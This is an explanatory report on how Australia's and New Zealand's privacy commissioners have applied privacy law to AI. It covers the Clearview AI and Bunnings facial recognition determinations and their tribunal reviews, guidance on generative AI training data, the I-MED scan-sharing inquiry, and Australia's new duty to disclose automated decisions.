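# How the Australian and New Zealand privacy commissioners have regulated AI

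## The two privacy regulators, their laws, and the Clearview AI case of 2019 to 2024

Australia and New Zealand have no general statute on artificial intelligence. Much of their regulation of AI has come from privacy commissioners, independent officials who enforce general laws on how organisations handle information about people. Those laws apply to AI because AI systems use such information, including photographs of faces, customer records and text copied from the web. The commissioners have applied the laws to a company that copied billions of images of faces from the internet and to retailers that scanned shoppers' faces. They have also issued guidance to firms that build or buy generative AI.

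### Two offices and two Acts

Australia's federal privacy regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which also oversees freedom of information. From 2018 Angelene Falk was both Information Commissioner, the head of the office, and Privacy Commissioner, according to Information Age's *Separate privacy information and FOI commissioners appointed*. The government separated the two jobs again in late 2023. The OAIC (2023) announced that Carly Kind would start as Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024, and AFIA's *Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner, OAIC* gives her term as five years. She came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Falk remained Information Commissioner until August 2024, when Elizabeth Tydd succeeded her, according to the OAIC's *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner*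 (2024). New Zealand's regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), has a single commissioner. Michael Webster took that post in July 2022.

Each country's Privacy Act rests on 13 broad principles, with few rules for particular technologies. Australia's are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), in the Privacy Act 1988, and New Zealand's are the Information Privacy Principles (IPPs), in the Privacy Act 2020. Both sets protect personal information, which in Australia means information about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. Australian law applies stricter rules to some of this information, called sensitive information. It includes biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face or other bodily trait that software uses to recognise someone, and any biometric information meant for automated identification. Under APP 3.3, an organisation generally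 needs a person's consent to collect sensitive information. Narrow exceptions include the "permitted general situations" in section 16A of the Act, such as a serious threat to life or safety. New Zealand's Act has no equivalent class and relies less on consent. An agency has to show that it needs the information for a lawful purpose connected with its work.

Australia's Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, though a small business loses the exemption if it trades in personal information. New Zealand's Privacy Act has no small-business exemption.

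A commissioner can act on these principles in several ways, which differ a good deal in force. Guidance explains how the commissioner reads the law. Ignoring it is not itself a breach, but an organisation that does so may well breach the principle it explains. A determination is an Australian commissioner's formal decision on whether a named organisation has breached the Act, with orders about what it must do. A code binds everyone in its field. Webster issued one for biometrics in 2025, and its rules replace the 13 principles for that kind of information. Australia also has codes, including one for government agencies that mattered in the Clearview case.

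A determination is binding, but an Australian commissioner cannot enforce it alone. If the organisation does not comply, the commissioner has to go to court under section 55A of the Act, and the court considers afresh whether there was a breach. The commissioner can also ask a court for civil penalties under section 13G. Jacobson, Zhang and Liu note in *A clear link* that the maximum penalty rose significantly in 2022; for a company it is now at least A$50 million. A 2024 amendment added compliance and infringement notices, which need no prior court case. The organisation can take a determination to a tribunal, which can remake the decision. This was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) until October 2024 and has since been the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART).

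New Zealand's commissioner can issue a compliance notice ordering an agency to remedy a breach, and the Human Rights Review Tribunal can enforce it. The largest fine under the 2020 Act is NZ$10,000, and Webster has called for stronger penalties. The commissioner also cannot allow or ban a biometric technology, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Why is the Privacy Commissioner okay with biometrics?*. The power to write binding rules on how organisations use these technologies therefore matters more in New Zealand than it might elsewhere.

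### A search engine for faces

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition technology (FRT), software that turns faces into templates and compares them. Its web crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copies pictures of faces from public sites, including social media. Software then reduces each face to a vector, Clearview's form of template, and stores the vectors in a separate database. A customer, typically a police officer, uploads a photograph known as a probe image. The system makes a vector from that too, looks for close matches, and returns the matching pictures with links to the pages where they appeared, which the customer can use to find the person's name. When Falk ruled on the tool in 2021, its library held more than three billion images. Crikey reported that by early 2024 the company put the figure at 40 billion.

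Several Australian police forces tried the tool between October 2019 and March 2020. The OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021) describes the best documented trial, by the Australian Federal Police (AFP). From 2 November 2019 to 22 January 2020, members of an AFP-led centre against child exploitation had free access. They uploaded photos of Australians' faces, sometimes to test the tool and sometimes to identify suspects and victims in live investigations. Nobody had first assessed Clearview's security, its accuracy or the risks of sending such photos to a company overseas.

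In January 2020 the New York Times published an exposé of Clearview. The OAIC began inquiries that month and opened a formal investigation in March, according to Sadler's *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians*. In July it began working with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The two offices gathered evidence together, but the OAIC (2021) explained that each had to reach its own outcome under its own law.

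### What Falk decided

Clearview first argued that the Act did not apply because the company was American and did not handle personal information. *Op-ed* (Richardson, Goldenfein and Andrejevic, 2022) sets out the second argument, that the scraped pictures came without names and the vectors were used only to tell faces apart. Falk rejected it because a picture of a face is about the person in it, and that person is reasonably identifiable when the company is selling a service that identifies people. The same reasoning applied to the templates, which were also sensitive information.

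Falk made the determination on 14 October 2021 and published it on 3 November. As the OAIC (2021) announced, it found five breaches:

- Clearview collected sensitive information without consent (APP 3.3).
- It collected personal information by unfair means (APP 3.5).
- It did not take reasonable steps to notify people of the collection (APP 5).
- It did not take reasonable steps to ensure that the information it disclosed was accurate (APP 10.2).
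- It did not take reasonable steps to put in place practices, procedures and systems for complying with the principles (APP 1.2).

The finding of unfairness is the most interesting of these because it applies to scraping in general, not only to biometrics. Falk called the covert collection "unreasonably intrusive and unfair". According to Richardson and colleagues, Falk reasoned that people did not know Clearview was copying their pictures and had no reason to expect it. The information was sensitive, and only a tiny fraction of the people in the database would ever have anything to do with the police. Police use gave the collection some public purpose, but its underlying purpose was profit. Falk also warned that the police might misidentify someone, that people cannot replace leaked biometric data, and that those who believe they are under constant surveillance may behave less freely. Clearview's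 own patent application listed dating and retail among possible uses, which weakened its defence based on law enforcement.

Posting a photograph on social media did not count as consent to any of this. Falk said people who do this don't expect a company to make templates from the photograph for an unrelated purpose. According to Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?*, people who wanted to opt out had to send Clearview a picture, which the company also converted into a vector, and Falk treated that conversion as a further breach.

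Falk ordered Clearview to stop collecting facial images and templates from people in Australia and to destroy those it already had within 90 days. She did not fine the company, because a determination cannot include a fine.

A second determination, in December 2021, dealt with the AFP, which had not done a privacy impact assessment (a written study of a system's privacy risks). The code for government agencies requires one before any high-risk project. Falk acknowledged that facial recognition may bring public benefit with proper safeguards, and she did not tell the police to avoid it. The AFP had to retrain staff and hire an independent assessor to review its procedures. This was the easier of the two cases because the AFP was in the country, accepted that the Act applied to it and had already committed to improving its privacy governance. But Crikey has reported that the AFP kept meeting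 Clearview after Falk's criticism, and passed evidence to third parties who ran it through the company's software.

Richardson and colleagues thought the Clearview findings were sound on their facts but questioned how far the reasoning would apply to other cases. They compared the findings with an earlier determination against the convenience chain 7-Eleven, which had photographed customers as they filled in a survey. The chain's software estimated their age and gender, and checked whether the same face had answered twice within 20 hours. Falk held that this too was biometric identification, since the software could distinguish one customer from the rest. But software can distinguish a person from others without establishing who they are, and no court had endorsed Falk's broader reading of identification. Software that only guesses a shopper's age or mood and keeps no picture might fall outside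 the Act.

### The tribunal and the question of reach

Clearview applied to the AAT on the day Falk published the determination. The main question was whether an American company with no office or revenue in Australia had an "Australian link" under section 5B of the Act. At the time of the determination, this required the company to carry on a business in Australia and to have collected or held personal information there.

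Senior Member Damien O'Donovan ruled on 8 May 2023 that Clearview met both requirements. Smith, Bloch and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*. A foreign company carries on business in Australia if it repeatedly does things there that make up or support its business. Those acts need not be commercial in themselves, and no human has to perform them. Clearview needed images for its search service, and its crawler repeatedly requested them from servers in Australia. Each request was therefore one of the transactions its business depended on. When an Australian server sent an image in reply, Clearview had collected information in Australia.

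However, O'Donovan held that copying pictures counted as business in Australia only if the server was there. If an Australian posted a picture to a global social network and the crawler copied it from a machine in the US, that did not count. Nor did copying from a site with an address ending in ".au" if the site was on a foreign server. Large platforms keep copies of the same picture in many countries, so Clearview could leave the Act's reach by no longer collecting from servers in Australia and still gather a large share of Australian faces.

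An amendment in December 2022 removed the second requirement. Once a company carries on business in Australia, the Act now governs everything it does with personal information anywhere, including information about people with no connection to the country. Smith and colleagues describe this as a generally acknowledged drafting accident. If a company like Clearview has one crawler that regularly visits Australian servers, its whole worldwide database comes under Australian law, but if it blocks those servers, it may be outside that law.

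Clearview also argued that it was exempt as a small business. *The decision is clear* (Kneller, Lynch and Pace, 2023) reports that this argument failed because Clearview's turnover exceeded A$3 million and because it disclosed personal information for a benefit.

Falk did less well on the breaches than the headlines suggested. O'Donovan agreed that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and, as a consequence, lacked systems for compliance. Lander & Rogers' *Case study* records that the tribunal found no breach of any other principle, and Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023) notes that it did not regard the scraping as unfair. That is a real loss for the regulator, because the rule against unfair collection would have been a more useful precedent against companies that scrape ordinary personal information, such as names or blog posts.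 Those companies do not need consent in the same way, since the consent rule in APP 3.3 protects faces only because they become sensitive information once someone uses them for identification.

### An order that nobody could check

The tribunal left the terms of any orders to a later hearing, and the lawyers argued about them in mid-2023, in correspondence that Crikey obtained. In June the government's lawyers asked for an order that Clearview confirm it had deleted images taken from Australian servers. Relying on the 2022 amendment, they also asked that it delete pictures whose web domain, location data or social media account pointed to Australia. Clearview answered that it had blocked Australian servers by their internet addresses since January 2023, more than a year after Falk's order, and that it had collected no new images anywhere since pausing in October 2022. Its evidence was a six-paragraph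 witness statement. When the government's side asked for proof, Clearview's Australian lawyer replied that the technology was simple and that Wikipedia explained it. The company eventually agreed to an order that it prove it had stopped. On 8 August 2023 it withdrew its application, and the hearing never took place.

Because the withdrawal came before the AAT issued a final decision, Falk's 2021 determination stayed in force as written. Clearview therefore remains subject to findings that the tribunal had examined and disagreed with, including the one on unfairness. It avoided the more precise orders that the tribunal was about to make, which would have required proof.

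Clearview maintained throughout that it could not obey an order about Australians because it could not tell which people in its images were Australian. Its lawyer wrote in August 2020 that the company was unable to determine "the location or nationality of individuals depicted". Hoan Ton-That, its Australian chief executive, told the news service MLex in January 2024 that there was no way to know without citizenship data. He added that, according to legal advice, the orders did not cover images from servers outside Australia.

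This argument has some merit, because a face alone doesn't show that someone in New York is Australian. But the order covered individuals in Australia, not citizens, and the tribunal described the company's raw material as images together with their metadata. A web address or location tag is decent evidence, though not proof, of where a picture came from. Clearview could therefore have deleted a good part of what the order covered, even if it could never have shown that it had found everything.

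The Greens senator David Shoebridge asked about Clearview's compliance at a Senate hearing on 29 May 2024. Kind replied that the office was looking into it, and that the question was a technical one about a company not present in the country. On 21 August the OAIC (2024) published Kind's decision that, "considering all the relevant factors", further action was not warranted at that time. The determination still stood. Kind gave few reasons for taking no further action: the OAIC had already investigated the company, as had regulators in at least three jurisdictions, and there was a class action in the US.

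Internal papers that the OAIC later released under freedom of information law show that in June 2024 its lawyers estimated the cost of a court case to enforce the determination at A$550,000 if Clearview contested it and A$210,000 if it did not. A contested case might take one to two years to reach judgment. The office had already paid a security firm, CyberCX, about A$20,000 for a report, and staff were working with a reduced budget. The papers also show that staff had noted news of the American class action, in which the plaintiffs accepted a share of Clearview's value because the company could not have paid a judgment. Staff observed that a regulator could not settle on such terms.

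Early drafts of the public statement were franker than the final one. They had Kind saying that there was no evidence of a continuing breach, and that the limits of current technology made it hard to establish whether Clearview was still operating in Australia. A staff lawyer advised against discussing what the office had learned because this would only highlight its "limitations in preventing scraping under the Privacy Act". The lawyers also worried that a direct warning against using Clearview would suggest that the company was still in breach and that the OAIC was doing nothing about it. Kind's own version left out both the lack of evidence and the technical difficulty.

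Infosecurity Magazine's *Australia Calls Off Clearview AI Investigation Despite Lack of Compliance* objected that the firm had never shown that it complied, and quoted Shoebridge's view that the suspicion of continued scraping "absolutely warrants further investigation". How's *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* also reported that doubts about compliance remained. These critics are right on the facts. Nobody outside Clearview has established that it deleted anything, and Kind's reasons concern whether more effort was worthwhile, not whether the company had obeyed. Still, the decision looks more defensible with the internal papers than with the published statement alone. The OAIC might have spent half a million dollars on a judgment that it could not collect on and whose effect it could not verify. The UK's experience was hardly more encouraging, as the ICO's jurisdiction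 to fine Clearview £7.5 million was still in dispute in 2025, in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Kind instead said in the statement that scraping of this kind was "increasingly common" because developers of generative AI wanted data, and that the OAIC would soon publish guidance for them. The OAIC had also begun to press the sites that hold the pictures. On 24 August 2023, two weeks after Clearview withdrew, the Australian and New Zealand regulators and ten others issued a joint statement on scraping. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Joint statement published on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) lists the other ten as the regulators of Argentina, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. The twelve regulators reminded companies that privacy law in most countries still protects information that anyone can see online,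 and that social media companies and other hosts have to guard it against unlawful scraping. Their suggested measures included detecting bots and blocking the internet addresses that scrapers use.

Bird & Bird's *Data scraping to harvest personal information is on the rise* notes that the statement created no new legal duties. The regulators did, however, send it directly to the largest social media companies and give them about a month to comment. A year later the OAIC and 16 counterparts issued further expectations, described in the OAIC's *Global privacy authorities issue follow up joint statement on data scraping*. Platforms are easier to find than scrapers, and some had already sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters.

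## Guidance on generative AI and automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

New Zealand's commissioner had been advising organisations on generative AI for more than a year when Kind promised guidance for its developers in August 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, became a public topic after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. One obvious privacy risk was that staff would paste customers' letters and records into the chatbot.

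### Webster's expectations

Webster announced a set of expectations on 25 May 2023, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner outlines expectations around AI use* (2023). They apply to businesses as well as public bodies, and Webster wanted all of them to think about the consequences of generative AI "before they start". Newshub's *Privacy Commissioner says groups should be 'clear and upfront' about AI content* (2023) counted seven expectations. The list grew to eight when engagement with Māori became a separate item:

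- Senior leaders should approve the tool after considering its risks and how to reduce them.
- The organisation should ask whether the tool is necessary and proportionate, or whether something else would do the job.
- It should carry out a privacy impact assessment before it uses the tool.
- It should tell people how, when and why it is using the tool.
- It should engage with Māori about the risks to their information, which they may regard as a taonga, or treasure.
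- It should have procedures for checking accuracy and for answering people who ask to see or correct their information.
- A person should review what the tool produces before the organisation acts on it.
- Staff should not enter personal information unless the provider has confirmed that it will not keep or disclose it.

Some of these expectations restate the law. An agency must already take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate before using it (IPP 8), and people can already ask to see and correct the information it holds about them (IPPs 6 and 7). Others, such as privacy impact assessments and human review, go beyond what the Act requires. The last expectation is probably the most useful, because an office manager can make it a rule for staff immediately.

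The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) warned on its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* page that the contents might change as the technology did. In September 2023 it published fuller guidance on AI and the information privacy principles (IPPs), with a one-page summary. Both are on its AI page. HGM Legal's *Innovate at the speed of trust* (2023) points out that the guidance covers all AI tools, not only generative ones. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 13 Oct. 2023* (2023) says it applies both to agencies that build their own systems and to those that use AI to support decisions.

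The guidance sets out practical questions for agencies under the IPPs, including whether the training data behind a tool is relevant and reliable, why the agency collected the information, and how it will test that the tool is accurate enough for the job. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) was concerned that systems developed overseas might work poorly for New Zealanders, particularly Māori. In the OPC's *AI tools and the Privacy Act*, Webster again recommended doing the privacy impact assessment before starting.

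### Two Australian guides

The OAIC published two guides on 21 October 2024, one for organisations that use commercially available AI products and one for developers.

The guide for users says the Act covers personal information both in what staff type into an AI product and in what the product generates. If a tool infers something new about a customer, such as an illness, the organisation has collected that information and must justify the collection under APP 3. The OAIC expects organisations to check a product before adopting it and to tell people clearly when they are dealing with a chatbot. As best practice, it recommends keeping personal information out of publicly available AI tools, which is somewhat stricter than Webster's advice.

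The OAIC's developer guide covers companies that build, train or fine-tune generative models. Fine-tuning means adapting a finished model with a smaller set of data. The guide also covers foreign developers that carry on business in Australia, and the OAIC says that a company providing digital platform services to Australians generally does. A chatbot company with Australian customers would therefore find it much harder than Clearview did to argue that the Act does not apply to it.

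### Why public data is not free to use

A comment on an open forum is still personal information if it is about an identifiable person. A developer that scrapes such a comment is collecting personal information and has the same duties as any other collector.

The developer may collect only the personal information that is reasonably necessary for its purposes. The OAIC wants the developer to decide what the model is for and then work out how much personal information that requires. A model that drafts reports on brain scans needs scans and the matching medical reports, but perhaps not the patients' details in the files. The developer can leave out public social media profiles, skip sites that hold a lot of personal information, or filter names out before training. This advice works well for the brain scan model but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because almost any text might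 be useful. The OAIC accepts that the developer of a general-purpose model may not be able to assess all the privacy effects in advance.

The developer must also collect personal information by fair means. The OAIC regards scraping as generally covert, because people seldom know about it, and covert collection is usually unfair. Whether a particular case of scraping is unfair depends on what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the information is, what the model is for and what harm might follow. It also matters whether the person or someone else made the information public, and whether the developer lets people have their data removed.

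This part of the guide is the most open to challenge. The AAT had disagreed with Falk's finding that Clearview's scraping was unfair. A developer with good lawyers would surely argue that if copying faces for a police search engine was not unfair, copying blog posts to train a language model isn't either. The OAIC can answer that the AAT never made a final decision and that each case depends on its facts.

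A developer needs consent to scrape sensitive information unless an exception applies. Besides biometric templates, this category includes health information and information about a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. The OAIC gives the example of a developer that collects public profile pictures clear enough to recognise the people in them and infer their race or a medical condition. The developer cannot infer consent from a website's failure to block scrapers, and the person who posted a picture may not be the person in it. Without consent or an exception, the developer has to delete the sensitive information from the dataset.

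Taken literally, this rule is very demanding. Most clear photographs of a face allow some guess about race, and the web is full of people's political opinions. A company that trains a large model on much of the web could filter out a lot of this information but hardly all of it. The OAIC says that whether such models are lawful depends on the circumstances, and advises developers to assume that the Act applies when in doubt.

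These duties also apply when a developer uses someone else's dataset, because obtaining it counts as collection. The OAIC suggests asking the supplier where the data came from and writing assurances into the contract. With a free collection of web pages such as Common Crawl, there may be no terms to negotiate, so the developer may have to remove personal information itself. It also has to consider how to notify people it can't contact. The OAIC suggests publishing a notice that describes the kinds of sites scraped, with web addresses if possible, and waiting a reasonable time before training begins.

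### Reusing customers' records

Many companies don't need to scrape anything, because they already hold years of customer records. Under APP 6, an organisation may use personal information for the purpose for which it collected it. Any other use requires consent or an exception. The most relevant exception applies when the person would reasonably expect the new use and that use is related to the original purpose (directly related, if the information is sensitive).

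The OAIC uses the example of a bank that wants to give a developer past customer queries to fine-tune a language model for the bank's chatbot. The queries contain names and addresses, so the bank should first ask whether the developer needs those details. If the bank can remove them so that nobody is reasonably identifiable, the developer receives no personal information. If it can't, it has to consider that it collected the queries to answer them, and that training a chatbot is a different purpose. In the example, the bank therefore tells present and former customers about the plan and lets them opt out. It also updates its privacy policy and collection notice, and agrees with the developer on filters to stop the chatbot from repeating the training data.

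The OAIC presents this as compliance with APP 6, though it is not obvious which part of the principle the bank has satisfied. A customer who ignores the message has not consented, since the OAIC warns developers not to treat a failure to object as agreement. The bank must therefore be relying on reasonable expectations, but the OAIC also says that a new notice or policy will generally not be enough to change what people expected when they handed over their information. The bank seems to comply because it offers a real chance to refuse and the chatbot will do much the same job as the original replies. Its case would be much weaker if it sold the model to other companies.

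Two other examples in the guide show how much the timing of notice matters. In the first, a social media company has collected posts since 2010 to run its service. In 2024 it changes its privacy policy and uses the old posts to train a language model that it will license to others. The OAIC says the Act would not permit this where the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and users could not have expected it. In the second, a chatbot company tells users in a sentence above the text box that it will use their conversations to improve the model. They would probably expect this use, because they know about it before they type and the training improves the service they are using.

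### Accuracy in a model that produces likely text

APP 10 requires reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate. Language models make accuracy hard to ensure because they predict which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence about a person may be false. The OAIC gives the example that, without protective measures, a model asked how many times the letter b occurs in "banana" will generally answer two or three. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal information, so the Act applies to a developer even when the model made the statement up.

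Which steps are reasonable depends on how the model will be used. The OAIC expects much less of a system that writes songs than of one that summarises insurance claims for the staff who assess them. If the developer intends the output only as a guess about what may be true, the output may not need to be completely accurate, but the developer has to say clearly that it is a guess. Other possible steps include checking the training data, testing for biased or false output before release, and having a way to update the system when someone finds an error.

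This is a sensible reading of a principle that has only ever required reasonable steps. It is less useful to someone whom a chatbot has falsely described as a criminal, because that person would want a correction and the guide does not cover the right to correction under APP 13.

### The I-MED inquiry

The best test of the OAIC's approach so far involved data shared before the guides existed. In September 2024 Crikey reported that I-MED, Australia's largest radiology provider, had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai to train AI without the patients' knowledge. Annalise.ai, a joint venture between I-MED and the health technology company Harrison.ai, makes software that helps clinicians read scans. The AI was not generative, but the OAIC says many of the same privacy issues arise with narrower models.

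The OAIC made preliminary inquiries, which come before any formal investigation, and reported on them in August 2025. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies with their diagnostic reports. A study is one imaging session and may contain several images. I-MED had replaced names and other identifiers with coded values, shifted dates, grouped some details so that unusual patients did not stand out, and blanked out text on the images. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone.

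Kind closed the inquiries because the data had been de-identified well enough that it was no longer personal information. Under the Act, information is de-identified when it is no longer about an identifiable or reasonably identifiable person, and the risk of re-identification does not have to be zero. Because the scans met that test, I-MED did not need patients' consent to share them. The contract mattered because whether someone is reasonably identifiable depends partly on who holds the data and what they can do with it. I-MED had, however, shared personal information by mistake in a very small number of cases.

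The I-MED outcome gives companies a way to train AI on people's data without asking for consent, provided they de-identify it properly. This option is limited, because the developer guide treats de-identifying personal information as itself a secondary use, so APP 6 still applies to that step. A developer that collects names has also still collected personal information, even if it intends to remove them later. Free text is harder to de-identify than a scan, because a customer's complaint may describe a divorce or an accident in enough detail to identify the person even with every name removed.

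As of early December 2026, neither office appears to have made a formal finding against a generative AI developer. The OAIC (2026) announced on 7 October that it was investigating the privacy practices of Shenzhen Qingcheng Future Technology, which makes the phone app for HeyCyan smart glasses. Nothing so far suggests that this case will decide how the Act applies to training a model, so the OAIC's views on scraping for AI are still its own interpretation of the law.

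### The duty to disclose automated decisions

The next change in Australia is a binding rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act have to disclose certain automated decision-making (ADM) in their privacy policies. Parliament added the duty in 2024, as APPs 1.7 to 1.9. It applies when three conditions are met, which the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out:

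1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

Under APP 1.8, the privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and those in which they play a substantial and direct part. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers every such decision made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

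The duty can apply even when a person always makes the final decision, because the first condition expressly includes programs that only contribute. The explanatory memorandum, the government's commentary on the bill, says that a program may recommend a decision to a person or guide them in making one. The program's part is substantial if it is "a key factor in facilitating the human's decision making", and direct if it is directly connected with the decision.

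The technology need not be sophisticated, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* also stresses. The OAIC gives the example of a formula in an Excel spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The organisation has to disclose this use if the score is a key factor when a worker decides whom to help first, but it does not have to disclose a spreadsheet that only calculates callers' ages from their dates of birth.

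A harder example in the OAIC's paper is a fictional aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible, but always make the final decision themselves. The OAIC asked for views on this case in May 2026 without giving an answer. On the memorandum's wording, a recommendation on eligibility is very likely a key factor in the decision. It is less clear whether a summary alone would be, though one that left out an applicant's dementia could be just as decisive.

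Decisions with significant effects include those about government benefits, insurance contracts and access to health care, whether the person gains or loses. The effect may be more significant for a child or a vulnerable adult. It is less clear when pricing has a significant effect. The OAIC gave the hypothetical example of an online shop that charges a customer in a wealthy postcode A$100 for a book that costs someone in a country town A$35, and asked how large the gap would have to be for the effect to count as significant.

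The duty falls on whoever arranged for the program's use. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants is covered. An employer that merely lets managers use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments is also covered if those assessments determine promotions. A software company that hosts such a system for others but doesn't use it may not be covered.

The OAIC had planned to publish guidance by September 2026, and issued *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) on 30 September. Organisations then had ten weeks to identify which of their programs were covered and rewrite their policies.

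The December duty doesn't require an organisation to tell an applicant that a program helped to reject them, explain the result or reconsider it, and the organisation may leave commercially confidential details out of its disclosure. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty is lighter than the one Western Australia applied to its public sector from July 2026, which lets people ask for an explanation and for human intervention. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports the OAIC's response that disclosure helps people use rights they have under other laws, such as discrimination law. The December duty comes from the 2024 amendment and does not depend on the further privacy bill that the Australian government released in draft in 2026.

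Organisations may not disclose much. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 government agencies that had legal authority to use ADM and were already required by freedom of information law to publish information about how they operate. Only 17% disclosed that they used ADM. Another 9% were probably using it without saying so, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it.

### The first sweep and the first notices

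In January 2026, the OAIC began its first sweep of privacy policies, covering about 60 organisations in six sectors that collect information in person. The sweep was not specifically about AI. Maddocks' *A clean sweep* (2025) gives the examples of estate agents who take visitors' details at property inspections and pharmacies that ask for customers' details to send paperless receipts. Crotty's *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the OAIC chose businesses by size and location and paid particular attention to those that had already had a data breach. Businesses commonly gave a poor explanation of what they collected in person.

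On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time, using powers it gained in 2024. Neely (2026) explains in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that a privacy policy that lacks required content can now bring a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. Courts can impose much larger penalties, but the OAIC can impose this one without going to court first.

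The new ADM disclosures will be harder to check this way. Anyone reading a policy can see if it doesn't explain how to make a complaint. But if it doesn't mention automated decisions, the reader can't tell whether the company makes none or has failed to disclose them. The OAIC would have to examine how the company makes decisions to find out.

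## Facial recognition in Australian shops: the Bunnings and Kmart cases, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, the consumer group CHOICE reported that three Australian retailers were scanning shoppers' faces. Until then, shoppers had no easy way of knowing. According to CHOICE's *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, the retailers were the hardware chain Bunnings, the discount department store Kmart, and the electronics and appliance retailer The Good Guys. Falk opened an investigation into Kmart on 11 July 2022, and Kmart switched its system off four days later. Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act* dates the Bunnings investigation to the same month. Kind took over both cases in 2024 and ruled against both companies, but the tribunal has reviewed only the Bunnings case so far.

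### How the Bunnings system worked

Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between 6 November 2018 and 30 November 2021. (The OAIC at first gave the number as 63.) The company wanted to spot repeat offenders, organised criminals and other people it considered a threat to staff or customers, and it kept a database of them. Mallesons' *Proceed with caution* describes what happened when someone walked in:

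1. Security cameras captured the person's face.
2. Software turned the image into a set of vectors, which is a biometric template and therefore sensitive information.
3. A server in the store compared the template with the database, using only its working memory.
4. If the templates matched, the system alerted a small group of staff. Someone also checked the match by eye.
5. If they did not match, the system deleted the person's data, on average within 4.17 milliseconds.

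The process took a fraction of a second for nearly every shopper, but Bunnings kept the data of people in its database for future comparisons.

### Why Kind ruled against Bunnings

Kind made the determination on 29 October 2024 and published it on 19 November. The OAIC's *Bunnings determination* lists four breaches. Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent (APP 3.3) and had not taken reasonable steps to tell people about it (APP 5.1). Its privacy policy left out required information (APP 1.3), and the company lacked the practices and systems it needed to comply with the principles (APP 1.2).

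The first issue was whether Bunnings had collected anything from the shoppers whose data it deleted at once. Under the Act, an organisation collects personal information when it gathers the information for inclusion in a record, and a record can be an electronic device. The Act sets no minimum time, so Kind treated a template held for milliseconds as collected. There is also a practical reason for this reading. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind pointed out that the comparison itself puts people at risk, since a false match could lead staff to throw someone out or the police to contact them.

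Nobody had consented, so Bunnings needed an exception. Two of the seven permitted general situations in section 16A are the likeliest to fit a shop:

- An organisation may collect sensitive information if it is unreasonable or impracticable to get consent, and if it reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety.
- It may also do so if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct related to its own functions, and if it reasonably believes that the collection is necessary for it to take appropriate action.

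Both exceptions require a reasonable belief that the collection is "necessary". Kind reads this as more than helpful or convenient but less than indispensable. A manager's sincere belief is not enough, because the facts also have to support it. Kind decides whether they do by asking whether the technology is suitable for dealing with the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives were available, and whether the benefits are proportionate to the loss of privacy.

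Kind thought Bunnings failed on all three. The system could recognise only people the company already knew about, who made up a small portion of its security threats. Facial recognition can also produce false matches, and a mask or balaclava can defeat it. As for alternatives, Kind accepted in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* that the technology may have been efficient and cost-effective, but called it "the most intrusive option". Kind also considered it disproportionate, because Bunnings had probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge to find a much smaller number of offenders.

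Kind ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement about it, and to destroy the remaining data after a year. Bunnings (2024) announced on the day of publication that it would ask the ART to review the decision. Its managing director, Mike Schneider, maintained that the use of the technology had appropriately balanced privacy and the safety of staff and customers.

### What the tribunal changed

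On 4 February 2026 the ART agreed with Kind on most of the law but reached a different result. It held that Bunnings had collected every shopper's information, even though the data was held only in a computer's working memory. It accepted Kind's three questions as the relevant ones and upheld the findings on notice and governance. The OAIC reported that Bunnings should have given customers appropriate notice and completed a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks.

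But the tribunal answered the three questions in Bunnings' favour. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for businesses, goes through its reasons.

The tribunal accepted that the system could identify only a fairly small share of offenders, but still considered it suitable. When staff knew a past offender had come in, they could remove the person straight away, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after they had stolen something or made threats. Staff also felt safer, and having a person check each match dealt adequately with the risk of false matches.

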